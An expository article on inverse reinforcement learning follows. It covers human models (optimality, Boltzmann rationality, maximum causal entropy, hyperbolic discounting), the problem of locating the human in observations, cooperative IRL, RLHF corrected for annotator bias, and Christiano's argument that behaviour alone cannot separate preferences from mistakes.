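# Modelling and locating the human in inverse reinforcement learning

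## Inverse reinforcement learning and where the human enters it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The learner, a computer program, observes the agent's behaviour, assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and tries to infer that function. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program instead starts with the reward function and finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed IRL in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it two years later. By then, economists had been estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices for over a decade, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and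 Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields ended up with closely related mathematics.

People turn to IRL when they cannot write the reward function down. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody has a comparable rule for scrambling an egg. Writing down everything a person cares about is much harder still, which is why AI safety researchers took an interest in IRL.

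### States, actions, rewards and discounting

IRL describes behaviour using a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone making a series of choices under uncertainty. For example, Ana has a houseplant that is in one of two states each morning, healthy or wilted, and she has two actions, watering it or leaving it. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. In this example, the plant will certainly be healthy tomorrow if Ana waters it and wilted if she leaves it. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.) Ana's reward function gives her 2 for a morning with a healthy plant and subtracts 1 for watering. Her policy gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "water with probability 0.7, whatever the plant looks like".

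Watering costs something today and pays tomorrow, so the model also needs a rate of exchange between days. This is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t days from now counts for γᵗ times its face value, and the value of a policy is the expected total

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward on day t. An optimal policy makes V as large as possible. Start Ana off with a healthy plant and a γ of 0.9. If she waters every day she nets 1 a day, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If she never waters, she gets 2 this morning and nothing after that. So she should water. Now let γ be 0.4, which describes someone who discounts tomorrow heavily. Watering comes to about 1.67, leaving the plant alone still comes to 2, and the plant wilts. Ana's liking for the plant and her dislike of the chore are the same in both cases.

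### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The learner is given everything about the decision process except the rewards.

Suppose Ana waters every day. Let h be the value she places on a healthy morning and c the effort of watering. The effort comes today and the healthy morning tomorrow, so watering is optimal whenever c ≤ γh. If γ = 0.9, the learner can infer only that c ≤ 0.9h, however long it watches her. The true values, h = 2 and c = 1, satisfy this, but so do h = 200 and c = 1, and h = 0 and c = 0. The last pair would mean that Ana has no preference about anything, including whether she waters.

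Ng and Russell derived a general version of this inequality. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives it for a policy that takes the same action, a₁, in every state, with rewards that depend on the state alone:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state for someone who keeps taking a₁. The condition therefore means that taking another action for one step and then returning to a₁ never gains anything. A reward function of all zeros always satisfies it. Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy, and addressed it by preferring reward functions under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives an answer, but the wide margin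 isn't evidence that Ana feels so strongly about her plant.

Before any of this can start, somebody has to hand the learner four things:

- A state space, which for Ana is just "healthy" and "wilted". The classical methods also supply the transition probabilities. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a paper on attributing goals and beliefs to systems, notes that other methods generally get this information from recorded trajectories instead.
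- A set of actions, here "water" and "leave".
- A record of who did what, in the form of sequences of states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build into their definition of IRL the assumption that the learner observes all of these sequences perfectly.
- A human model, meaning the assumed rule by which a person's reward function and beliefs produce the person's policy. As AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, nobody can get from a policy back to a reward function without assuming something about how the two relate. Ng and Russell assumed optimality. Several later methods assume Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely.

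The human model rightly gets much attention in the literature, but the record of who did what is a stranger input. By the time a learner receives the entry "healthy, water", somebody has already decided that there is a person in the scene, that the arm over the pot belongs to her and the watering can does not, and that the last ten seconds count as one action called watering. Russell's original statement of the problem relied even more heavily on such decisions. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) lists the three givens in that statement: the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information given to the agent, and a model of the environment. Measuring the information given to Ana requires knowing where the boundary between her and her environment lies.

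In many applications, the agents are already labelled in the data. The motorway data that Arora and Doshi discuss consist of the paths of individual cars, so each car is an agent from the start. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, each of which already has a traveller taking one road after another. Labelling is harder for robots in the real world. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, point out that a robot watching a demonstration may also detect other objects and agents. In a laboratory or a simulator, the experimenters remove these beforehand. Elsewhere, the robot has to filter them out, and when there are many observations, it is difficult to identify the source of each.

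*IRL in General Environments*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the complaint more generally. Accounts of IRL often leave out how raw data would be turned into a record of human actions, or where the list of available actions would come from. The post's author felt that typical descriptions make IRL sound nearly complete, lacking only a stronger learning algorithm and an add-on for picking human actions out of video. A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, replied with some annoyance that people who had spent a year there would not think so. The author apologised for the impression but kept the narrower claim that they had never seen anyone present an idea about IRL and warn that it could fail at recognising the demonstrator's actions.

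### Copying a skill and learning values

How much the human model matters depends on what the learner is for. One use is to copy a skill. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm yields a policy that performs close to the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for a driver might be speed and distance from the next car. Then the value of any policy is V = w·μ, where w lists the weights and μ lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates. If the copy's μ matches the expert's μ, their values match too, whatever w is. The learner does not need to know which of the expert's moves were slips, either, because the copy only has to score about as well as the expert did with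 those slips included.

The other use is to learn what a person values well enough to act on those values better than the person does. In their 2007 paper on Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir already distinguished cases where knowledge of the rewards "is a goal by itself" from cases where someone wants a working policy.

If Ana waters the plant six days a week and skips Sundays, she may want Sundays free of chores more than she wants a healthy plant on Monday, or she may forget. A learner that only has to copy her can ignore the difference, since it will water six days a week either way. A learner that has to look after the plant for her needs to know which explanation is right, because it should water on Sunday if she forgets, but perhaps not if she prefers a dry plant to watering on Sundays. Her recorded behaviour is the same in both cases, and a human model that assumes optimality rules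 out forgetting before the learner has seen any data. More data of the same kind may not help, since *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality.

Syed and Schapire's 2007 method, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites, is a halfway case. It can find a policy that outperforms the human's without any theory of human error, but it assumes that every feature counts in the policy's favour. Someone has therefore already told the learner that the person wants more of each feature, which is part of what it was supposed to find out.

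People who don't aim to outperform the expert may still prefer a reward function to a copied policy, because the policy becomes outdated when the environment changes. Adams and colleagues describe experiments by Piot and others in which estimating the reward made performance worse when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed fixed, while IRL did clearly better when the reward was simple or the environment changed. Economists infer preferences for a similar reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so there is hardly any record of how Danes behave under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and others estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under different ones. But if the learner has interpreted a person's mistake as a preference, that error will remain in the reward function when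 the environment changes. If Ana gets a self-watering pot, a learner that has wrongly concluded she likes her plant dry on Mondays will switch the pot off every Sunday.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took up the second use directly. It identified two faults in the simple plan of having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and act on it. First, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn to want coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the objective of getting the human what the human wants. Second, the plan assumes that the demonstrator acts as if alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach it. A teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the pupil try.

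So they define a game with two players, H for the human and R for the robot. The game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world and a parameter θ, also chosen at random, which fixes the reward function. Only H sees θ, but both players know how likely each value of θ was. At every step, both see the state and choose their actions, then see each other's action and receive the same reward. The rules don't require teaching or learning, but this setup gives H a reason to teach and R a reason to learn.

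In their worked example, H and R make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. H goes first and can make two items in any mix. R can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and R initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If H were acting alone, it would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But R would infer that H prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to H, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. H therefore does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.04 but lets R infer that H is nearly indifferent. A learner that assumed H was acting alone could explain that move only if θ were exactly 0.5.

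Cooperative IRL changes the human model to allow for a person who knows that a learner is watching, but it still labels the human in advance. The game's definition names H as a player and lists H's possible actions, and R sees directly which one H takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a single-agent problem whose hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so whatever R does not know about H at the outset is in θ. They contrast their approach with earlier work that modelled the human as part of the environment. This was the right contrast for their purpose, because an environment has no incentive to teach. But a robot in an actual kitchen meets the human as part of its environment. Russell's 2018 summary of the approach, which a commenter quotes under *IRL in General Environments*, starts from the premise that "The world contains a human and a machine."

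### World models and the universal prior

A learner with no labels would have only its observations, such as the pixels from a camera in Ana's kitchen, and a world model, the internal description of the world that it uses to predict those observations. Ortega (2026) points out in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* that a demonstrator's "actions" are just observations to a learner watching from outside. The camera records Ana's arm and the curtain beside it in the same way, as pixels.

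Many world models will fit the same pixels, so the learner needs a way to weight them before the data come in. Theorists often use a universal prior, an idea that goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more probability to those with shorter programs, roughly halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Say the learner has seen the digits 01 fifty times in a row. One program prints 01 forever. Another prints 01 fifty times and then prints only 1s. Both fit the data perfectly, but the second program also has to specify when to switch and what to print afterwards. If that takes ten more bits, it gets about a thousandth of the first program's weight, so the learner expects the next digit to be 0.

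Nobody can build this learner, because no computer can calculate the prior exactly. *IRL in General Environments* argues for studying such ideal learners anyway. A competent system needs a world model close to the truth, and an ideal Bayesian learner also ends up with one, so a failure in the ideal version of a proposal will probably reappear in any competent system based on the same idea. The Berkeley researcher disagreed, expecting real AI systems to look nothing like the ideal and doubting that an agent should be divided into "goals", "world model" and "planning". The objection is strong as a forecast about engineering, but the ideal learner is still useful for studying where the human enters, because its inputs don't already specify where the human is. Its best program for predicting the kitchen need not contain a clearly bounded part that corresponds to Ana.

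Learning what people want from what they do therefore involves two separate problems. The first is locating the human, which means identifying which process in the world is the human and which events are that process's inputs and actions. The second is inferring what the human wants from that process's behaviour, using a human model. Solving one problem does not solve the other. Suppose a flatmate waters the plant on Sundays and the learner attributes all the watering to Ana. Even with a flawless model of how Ana forgets things, it will conclude that she never forgot. If it instead tracks Ana perfectly, it still has to explain why she watered the plant on six days but not on Sunday.

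## How a human model turns actions into preferences

Once someone has located the human, the learner has a clean record of what Ana did and needs a human model to interpret it. Researchers usually write the model as a likelihood, P(actions | reward), which is the probability that Ana would act as she did if a given reward function were hers. Each human model below is a different formula for this likelihood.

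The likelihood starts from a reward function and gives a probability for the actions. The learner has to go the other way, and Bayes' rule lets it:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

P(reward) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to that reward function before observing Ana's actions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate reward function, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A reward function becomes more probable if it made Ana's actions more likely than the other candidates did.

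People may interpret one another's actions in a similar way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a figure moving through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. In some scenes the figure walked around a wall, ignoring a gap that led straight towards B, and then took a few steps that suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because anyone heading for B would have used the gap. The best of the likelihood models correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A simple rule based only on the figure's latest step reached 0.96, so the evidence for the fuller model comes mostly from those few scenes. The experiment tested only how people interpret behaviour, so it doesn't show how they choose.

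### Three rules for choosing

All three of the standard rules need a number for how good an action is once its consequences are included. For someone who will choose perfectly from tomorrow on, that number is

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here R(s, a) is today's reward for action a in state s, s′ is tomorrow's state, and the maximum is over tomorrow's actions a′. In the plant example, Q\* for watering accounts for both today's effort and tomorrow's healthy plant.

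**Perfect optimality** gives probability 1 to the action with the highest Q\* and 0 to all others, with ties shared equally. It describes a person who never slips, forgets or misjudges a consequence, so a single mistake makes the learner rule out the true reward function.

**Boltzmann rationality** allows for slips:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. When β is 0, Ana picks at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect optimality. In between, she makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones. The rule assumes that Ana is very capable because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. The noise affects only her choice of action, and it has no bias except towards better actions.

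**Maximum causal entropy**, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published in 2010, has a different starting point. Abbeel and Ng's method only required a policy to match the expert's feature totals, and many policies do. Maximum causal entropy picks the one that is as unpredictable as possible while still matching those totals, so that it builds in no further assumptions about the expert. ("Causal" means that each choice may depend only on what has happened so far.) The resulting policy is

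P(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

This is the Boltzmann rule with a "soft" maximum, V, in place of the ordinary maximum in Q\*. The two rules can differ when one choice leads to others. Suppose Ana can turn left, towards one café, or right, towards two. All three cafés are worth 1 to her, β is 1, and the delay doesn't matter. Under the Boltzmann rule above, she turns left half the time, because the best café on either side is worth 1. Under maximum causal entropy, V is 1 on the left and ln(2e), about 1.69, on the right, so she turns right two-thirds of the time and visits each café a third of the time.

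If a learner sees Ana turn right two times in three and uses maximum causal entropy to infer her preferences, it can conclude that she likes all three cafés equally. If it uses the Boltzmann rule, it will conclude that the cafés on the right are worth about 0.7 more. As a description of a person, maximum causal entropy implies that Ana is drawn towards places with more options even when the extra options are no better. That may be true of some people, but the derivation gives no evidence for it, because its aim was to assume little.

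The older, non-causal version of the idea assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) notes that this is feasible only with finite sets of states and actions, and that it becomes intractable as the trajectories get longer.

### Coffee or tea

Ana's office has free coffee and free tea. Over 100 mornings she takes coffee 88 times and tea 12 times. Nothing much follows from either choice, so the value of each action is just its reward, and the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy rules coincide. Let Δ be the reward of coffee minus the reward of tea. Then

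P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

and therefore

βΔ = ln(P(coffee) / P(tea))

The data are most probable when P(coffee) is 0.88, which makes βΔ equal to ln(88/12), or about 2.

A Bayesian learner would keep some probability on other values, with less on those that fit the record badly. If it started with equal probabilities for βΔ = 1 and βΔ = 2, then after 100 mornings it would assign the second about 760 times the probability of the first. Values between roughly 1.4 and 2.6 would still fit the record reasonably well.

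Perfect optimality fits Ana's choices much worse. If she always chose the drink with the higher reward, she couldn't prefer coffee, because she drank tea 12 times, or tea, because she drank coffee 88 times. That leaves only exact indifference, with Ana in effect tossing a coin each morning. But a fair coin is about a hundred trillion times less likely to produce her record than the Boltzmann rule with βΔ = 2.

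The record gives only the product of β and Δ, so any pair of values with that product fits the 100 mornings equally well. If the learner assumes β = 1, it concludes that coffee is worth 2 more than tea. If it assumes β = 4, the difference is 0.5. In the first case Ana has a strong preference but is careless about acting on it, while in the second her preference is mild and she is more careful.

The choice of β matters when the learner has to weigh the drinks against something else. Suppose the office starts charging 50p for coffee, and a pound is worth one unit of reward to Ana. The learner with β = 4 expects her to be indifferent, so it predicts coffee half the time. The learner with β = 1 predicts coffee 82% of the time. Observing her choices for a few weeks would show which β predicts them better, provided the learners are right about what a pound is worth to her.

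*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the same calculation for any number of options. If p(a) is the share of occasions on which a person picks option a, then

R(a) = (1/β)(ln p(a) − average of ln p) + constant

With β = 1 and the constant set to 0, Ana's inferred values are about 1 for coffee and about −1 for tea. The constant doesn't affect her choices, so it has to be set by convention.

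Researchers can also estimate β from data, but the result depends on what else the model allows. Baker and colleagues open their paper with a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back. She may have changed her mind, or she may have had a letter to post first. A model in which everyone has one fixed goal can only explain this as erratic behaviour, which means giving her a low β. The same thing happened when Baker and colleagues fitted their models to the maze ratings. The model with a single fixed goal fitted best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model that allowed goals to change and 2.5 for the one that allowed a stop on the way. So a low β may mean that the person is careless, or that the learner's model allows too few reasons for what the person did.

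### False beliefs and temptation

People make some mistakes systematically, and a learner that treats these as random noise infers the wrong preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A Boltzmann learner would predict this person's smoking very well but infer that they like to smoke.

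Their own human model keeps the Boltzmann rule but adds two kinds of systematic error. First, the person may have false beliefs, for instance that a closed restaurant is open, and plan around them. Second, the person may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steep the discounting is. Under the standard model's exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so plans don't change merely because time has passed. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first day of waiting reduces the value by a much larger proportion than the thirty-first. Someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

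Their restaurant example turns this into a problem of inference. Alice sets out along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Suppose the doughnuts are three steps away and worth 4 to her, the café is five steps away and worth 7, and k is 1. At the start, the doughnuts count for 4/4 = 1 and the café for 7/6, about 1.17, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts count for 4 and the café, now two steps away, for 7/3, about 2.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her Naive because she plans as though her later self will weigh things as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, meaning she foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

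If a learner knows that Alice is Naive, that k is 1 and that the doughnuts are worth 4, it can infer from her path that the café is worth more than 6, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 12, or she would have walked past the shop. Evans and colleagues get the same kind of answer while assuming less about Alice's psychology. Their program computes a probability for each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. For Alice's path, it finds that either her choices are very noisy, or she is Naive and the café is only somewhat better than the doughnuts.

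False beliefs add further possible explanations for an action. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed. She may have taken that route to avoid the doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The learner can treat her path as evidence that she likes noodles only if it thinks she believed the shop was open.

To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too:

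- In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw paths like Alice's and Beth's after two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.
- The second experiment removed the earlier trips and the assurance about the walker's knowledge. Subjects wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the Naive path and 40 for the Sophisticated one. False beliefs and simple preferences now came up more often than temptation, and the program also rated them higher.
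- In the third, 50 subjects saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the subjects thought so. A model without time-inconsistent choice infers a preference for doughnuts.

The third result is the most striking, because the less frequent choice comes out as the preferred one, but it is also the weakest statistically. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the subjects may have been evenly split. An even split would still count against the view that people read the most frequent choice as the preferred one, but it wouldn't give much support to the program's answer.

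The subjects' judgments are also an odd measure of what someone wants, because the walker was fictional and had no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives. The model also builds in a choice by treating the undiscounted rewards as Alice's preferences, which favors what she wanted when she set out for the café over what she wanted at the doughnut counter. Many people would agree with that choice, but nothing in her path requires it.

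### Acting well on a wrong picture of the task

Neuroscientists have developed a related approach, called inverse rational control, for animals and people doing laboratory tasks. It assumes that the agent chooses optimally given its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. The learner then looks for the misunderstanding that would make the behaviour optimal.

Daptardar and colleagues tried this on a task in which an agent steers through a virtual landscape to catch a "firefly", a target that appears only briefly. The agent gets a reward for stopping close enough to it. Suppose the target is 12 metres away and each push of the controls moves the agent 1 metre, but the agent believes that it moves 1.2 metres. It will push ten times and stop 2 metres short. A learner that assumed the agent understood the controls would have to explain the shortfall in some other way, such as by laziness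 or a preference for stopping 2 metres before the target. Inverse rational control can attribute it to a false belief about the controls.

In this method, a program first learns the optimal policy for a range of possible task models, each with its own settings for things like the strength of the controls and the amount of random drift. It then searches for the settings under which the recorded actions are most likely. Solving for optimal behaviour takes the most computation, but the program does this before using any data, so it needn't repeat it for each new guess about the agent.

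Daptardar and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose settings they knew. In a simple version, where the agent could go left, go right or stop, the method's 95% intervals contained the true settings in almost all cases. The method also succeeded in a two-dimensional version with continuous steering, and reconstructed the agents' changing beliefs about where the firefly was. These results are good evidence that the fitting procedure works, but not that real animals reason this way, because the simulated agents were built to be optimal planners whose only errors were of the kind the method is designed to detect. The tests also recovered settings for movement and noise, whereas IRL has the harder task of recovering the rewards as well. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that finding both at once is in general ill-posed unless the model is tightly constrained.

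They constrain it by assuming that the agent knows the structure of the task and is mistaken only about some of its parameters. Within the family of models this allows, the program always finds settings that make the behaviour look rational, even when the agent is doing something else altogether. A later paper, *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), uses the method to learn an agent's internal model and reward function together.

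*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies the same idea to people following a target on a screen with a mouse. Its model has separate parameters for how blurrily a person sees the target, how shaky their movements are, how much they dislike effort, and how their internal model differs from the process that actually moves the target. Only the dislike of effort is a preference. The researchers can try to separate these factors because their own computer moves the target, so they know the true process exactly. A learner in Ana's kitchen doesn't have an exact account of how the kitchen works to compare with her beliefs.

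### People who are still learning what they like

In the models so far, the person's way of choosing is fixed. But someone trying a new film service is still learning what they like, and will sample genres they turn out to dislike. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) gives mathematical results on what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from their choices, without seeing the rewards the person sees.

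It considers two human models. In the weaker one, the only assumption is that the person has "no regret" in the long run. Regret is the total reward the person has missed by not taking the best action from the beginning, and no regret means that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify such a person's best action simply by assuming that whatever they chose last is best. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward missed by guessing this way is at most 1 more than the person's own regret.

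The observer can't count on learning anything more, for the same reason that Ana's daily watering was compatible with her having no preference. If she takes coffee every day from the first day, she has no regret whether coffee is her favourite or all the drinks are worth the same to her. So if the coffee machine breaks, the observer doesn't know whether to bring her tea or juice.

In the second human model, Ana follows the Boltzmann rule using her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates improve quickly enough. The observer can then recover the whole reward function by applying the earlier formula to her choice frequencies so far. If her total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows slightly faster than that, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

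Suppose instead that Ana first tries the office coffee and tea ten times each, then takes coffee on 78 of the next 80 mornings. The totals are again 88 and 12, so a learner that treats her as unchanging still estimates βΔ at 2. Her choices after the trial period alone give ln(78/2), or about 3.7. If she continues at the same rate, the estimate from her running totals will rise to about 3.3 after 1,000 mornings, because the early trials make up a shrinking share of the data.

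Under the Boltzmann rule, the observer learns more from a person who keeps making mistakes, because each occasional cup of tea is evidence about how much worse tea is. A person who has settled on coffee for good stops providing that evidence. This requires a much stronger assumption about the person. The observer must know β, each option must have come up at least once, and the guarantee weakens when some options are very rare. Boltzmann rationality also doesn't describe how people explore, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* has to add the assumption that Ana's estimates converge. It leaves models of bounded human rationality for later work.

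### The same rule in language models

Developers of language models use the Boltzmann rule on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses, the usual assumption is

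P(a person prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the coffee and tea formula with responses in place of drinks. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded comparisons likely. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically use one fixed β for every annotator and comparison, which treats all departures from the true scores as random noise.

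Psychologists have documented many systematic departures from rationality. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most rate "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If annotators prefer the wrong answer often enough, a reward model trained on their preferences will give it the higher score.

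Horter and colleagues kept the formula and let β vary from one comparison to the next. They asked a language model to judge how likely it was that the chosen response reflected a cognitive bias, a probability D, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

where c is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On their larger dataset they used c = 0.4 and k = 30, which is close to an on/off switch. A comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05.

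They tested this on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. The smaller has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and they used about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases from the larger. For each question they paired the correct answer with an answer typical of the bias, then simulated annotators who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, and used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before any of this training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger collection. They also repeated the experiment with milder and more severe bias:

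| Biased to correct preferences in training | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Horter and colleagues also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with equally poor results. When three comparisons in four favour the biased answer, the formula fits them best if that answer's score is higher by ln 3 (about 1.1) divided by β. Changing a fixed β therefore rescales the scores but leaves the biased answer ahead. If β varies between comparisons, the one favouring the correct answer can outweigh the other three, provided its β is more than three times as large as theirs.

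On the smaller collection, the method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% with a fixed β. It also beat the untrained language model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions, that difference was not statistically significant. Training on the larger collection had no significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness.

The improvement depends mostly on how well the judge that estimates D detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved on a fixed β by more than 80 points. For the four on which the judge was close to guessing, the improvement was at most 1 point. The judge also had to consider which answer the annotator had chosen. When Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, accuracy on the smaller collection fell to 9.4%, no better than a fixed β.

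So the method succeeds by using outside knowledge of which answers are mistakes. Some of that knowledge comes from the judge's own training, and some from Horter and colleagues, who used 20 labelled examples of each bias in the larger collection to find where the judge was systematically wrong. A low β also doesn't describe the biased annotators very well, because it represents someone choosing almost at random, whereas they reliably chose the wrong answer. In practice, the method discards their comparisons without needing a theory of why they made them.

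The annotators were simulated, and every question had an established right answer, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work on ordinary feedback. Horter and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They reply that they let it do so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That defence seems fair for Linda, because probability theory determines the right answer, but it is harder to apply to Alice, since there is no theorem to prove that she should have walked past the doughnuts.

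## Whether behaviour can separate what people want from their mistakes

Horter and colleagues could correct their simulated annotators because they had outside knowledge of which answers were mistakes. In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether perfect data could replace such knowledge. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find some reasonable account of roughly what that person wants. This is the "easy" problem because data and computing time are unlimited. Christiano thought it was still wide open, and that it would remain very hard even for a simple person in a toy world.

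His argument has five steps:

1. In many important uses, the learner has to make better decisions than the person. Otherwise it could just copy the table.
2. More accurate prediction doesn't achieve this. A perfect model of Ana predicts that she will skip watering on Sunday, and a machine that acts on the prediction will skip it too. Accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".
3. Any improvement therefore has to come from a model of mistakes, which determines which of Ana's choices the learner should keep and which it should override.
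4. The existing models of mistakes are too simple. People aren't rational agents with some noise on top. Evolution produced the tangle of processes behind their decisions, and if that tangle has a goal, it is probably reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values.
5. Ordinary training won't produce a better model of mistakes, because it selects for accuracy. Two models can predict Ana equally well and disagree about which of her choices were mistakes.

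The second step is hard to dispute, since nothing in the table marks the Sunday entry as an error. The fourth is more of a judgement about psychology, and Christiano allows an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are close enough to rational for a simple model of errors to work. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question isn't well defined.

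### When more tasks help

Even when a learner knows how a person chooses, many reward functions may lead to the same choices. For example, the learner that watched Ana water her plant every day assumed that she chose optimally, but couldn't tell whether a healthy plant was worth 2 to her or 200. Watching her in more situations can resolve this ambiguity.

Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), worked out how many tasks it takes to infer what a person wants. They assume the person has a private reward function θ that stays the same across tasks. Each task adds a known reward R, and the person acts optimally for θ + R. For a driver, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers things like not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

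If the learner can design the tasks, it can run a binary search. Say it starts from the fact that Ana values coffee at between £1 less and £1 more than tea. It offers both free and she takes coffee, so coffee is worth up to £1 more to her. It then charges 50p for coffee and she takes tea, so coffee is worth at most 50p more. Each task halves the range, and after seven it is less than 2p wide. The number of tasks grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error, and not with the number of states, because a single task can test every state at once.

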